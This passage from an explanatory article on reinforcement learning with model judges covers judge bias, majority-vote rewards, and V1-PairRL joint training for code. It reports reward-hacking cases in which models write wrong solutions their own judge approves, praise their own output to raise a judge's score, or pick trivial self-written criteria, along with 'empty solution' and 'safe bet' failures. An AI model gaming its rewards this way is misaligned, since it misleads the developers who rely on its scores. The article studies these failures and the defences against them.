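where r is the reward and τ sets the strength of the limit. Random errors in the reward push different samples in different directions, so over many samples they largely cancel. A persistent bias always pushes the same way. If a judge always gives one kind of wrong answer b more than a right one, the odds of that wrong answer grow by a factor of $e^{b/\tau}$ in every round.

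Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5. The wrong answer's share rises to 69%, 77% and 84% over three rounds.

Majority-vote rewards have this problem whenever the most common answer is wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this error from random variation in sampling. Drawing more samples removes the variation, but when the most common answer is wrong, it only makes the wrong reward more consistent. Wang and colleagues give less weight to questions with scattered votes, but a wrong answer with a large majority still looks reliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such an answer gains votes from round to round, and uses external tools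 to check answers before rewarding them.

Training can also make a model a worse judge. Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer safety-related prompts and judge its own answers, and took GPT-5's verdicts as the standard. Before training, the model agreed with GPT-5 on 84.8% of its answers. Three rounds of training on its own verdicts raised the quality of its answers from 89.9% to 92.2%.

The researchers then flipped some of the model's correct verdicts at random, which cut the initial agreement to 72.1%. This time, quality fell by 13.3 points, with only about half a point of that in the first round. Over the next two rounds, it fell by 12.8 points when the judge changed along with the model, but by only 0.1 when they kept the judge fixed. The experiment shows how a modest number of errors can grow once they affect the judge as well as the answers, although random flips aren't a persistent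 bias.

Yuan and colleagues object that a judge kept frozen during training can't improve as the model does. It may also have blind spots, which a model can find if it trains against the judge for long enough.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned rewards by answering questions about its own solutions. Its accuracy improved at first, but as training continued it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve as a judge. Giving the judge the true answers for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the drop.

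*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model in training can learn to exploit a judge more simply, by adding praise for its own output. The praise raises a model judge's score without making the output any better. The paper bases part of the reward on fixed rules that praise can't influence. If a model also writes the criteria for its own answers, it can choose a few trivial ones. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) guards against this by also checking each answer against a reference list of criteria.

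A rule against one trick can itself create a bias. K2's criteria penalise disclaimers and hedging and reward a single clear answer. Its developers acknowledge that K2 may therefore overstate its certainty on questions where caution would be better.

### Training the judge on known outcomes

If the training problems have checkable answers, developers can reward correct judgments as well as correct solutions. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) trained one model both to solve problems and to judge single solutions. With many samples per problem, this raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark by over 20% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

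V1-PairRL, the training method of Singh and colleagues, does the same with pairs. At each step, the model writes several programs for a problem, and tests show which are correct. The model then judges pairs of those same programs. One objective covers both tasks:

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{Gen}}(\theta) + \lambda J_{\text{PairVerif}}(\theta)$$

The constant λ was 1, so the two parts had equal weight. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. For judging, the model rates both programs from 1 to 10, and the method rescales the ratings to values $v_A$ and $v_B$ between 0 and 1. If $y_i$ is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, the judgment earns

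$$r_{\text{verif}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big[|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big]\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big)$$

Suppose program A is correct and program B is not. Ratings of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B receive a reward of 0.9. Ratings of 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B receive only 0.45, because B's rating is more than 0.2 from the truth and adds nothing to the reward. The reward depends on whether each rating is right, not directly on which program the judge prefers.

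The threshold of 0.2 prevents what Singh and colleagues call the safe bet collapse, in which the judge rates everything 0.5. Without the threshold, a rating of v has an expected reward of pv + (1 − p)(1 − v), where p is the judge's estimate of the probability that the program is correct. When p is 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 for every rating, so a judge that can't yet tell good programs from bad ones loses nothing by rating them all 0.5. With the threshold, a rating of 0.5 earns nothing, while a rating of 0 or 1 still earns 0.5 on average. Singh and colleagues report that removing the threshold also ruined the model's ability to write solutions.

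As a side effect, the threshold makes the reward higher for extreme ratings than for calibrated ones. If a judge is 60% confident that a program is correct, its expected reward is 0.6 for a rating of 1 but only 0.48 for a rating of 0.8. A high rating from the trained judge therefore needn't mean that the judge is almost certain the program is correct.

The other failure is the empty solution loop. If training includes pairs of two incorrect programs, the model can write empty or obviously broken programs, rate them near zero, and get the full reward for judging. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training only on pairs with at least one correct program, so a model that writes no correct programs gets no reward for judging either.

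### What joint training achieved

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 150 steps on 24,000 programming problems. In every version of the training, the model produced eight outputs per problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning all eight were solutions, while in joint training four were solutions and four were judgments of those solutions. A third version, V1-PointRL, had the same split but judged one solution at a time.

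With 16 samples per problem, V1-PairRL solved 53.9% of LiveCodeBench v5, and V1-PointRL solved 47.4%. The table shows V1-PairRL's lead in percentage points on three benchmarks. In the middle column, both models used the V1-Infer tournament to choose among their own samples.

| Benchmark | Lead over ordinary training, single sample | Lead over ordinary training, both with V1-Infer | Lead over V1-PointRL, each with its own way of judging |
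|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| CodeContests | 8.7 | 8.9 | 7.3 |

The two methods had equal budgets in training, but during selection V1-PairRL made 32 comparisons per problem while V1-PointRL made 16 separate judgments, so the last column also includes the advantage of more judging. On LiveCodeBench v5, the model with ordinary training reached 50.3% when it used V1-Infer, 2.9 points more than V1-PointRL. Nearly half of V1-PairRL's 6.5-point lead over V1-PointRL was therefore available without training the judge.

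The lead over ordinary training is about the same with and without the tournament. That suggests the joint training improved the solutions more than the model's ability to choose among them. Learning to find errors in finished programs may help a model avoid or correct them while it writes. On CodeContests, V1-PairRL also beat V1-PointRL by about 6 points on single samples, which is most of its 7.3-point lead after selection.

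Singh and colleagues trained another version to judge solutions that the original model had written before training began, instead of fresh samples, and it did worse on all three benchmarks. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' experiment, in which a changing judge worsened results, because their judge changed through training on its own verdicts, while V1-PairRL corrects its judge against test results at every step.

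That correction needs problems with checkable answers. These results also come from a single model with 4 billion parameters, trained only on code. In a later abstract, Singh and colleagues report gains of 3.8 to 10 points over ordinary and pointwise training, across code, mathematics and tasks without verifiable answers. For tasks without verifiable answers, the judge's training labels can't come from a test or an answer key, and any persistent bias in their source can become a training target.
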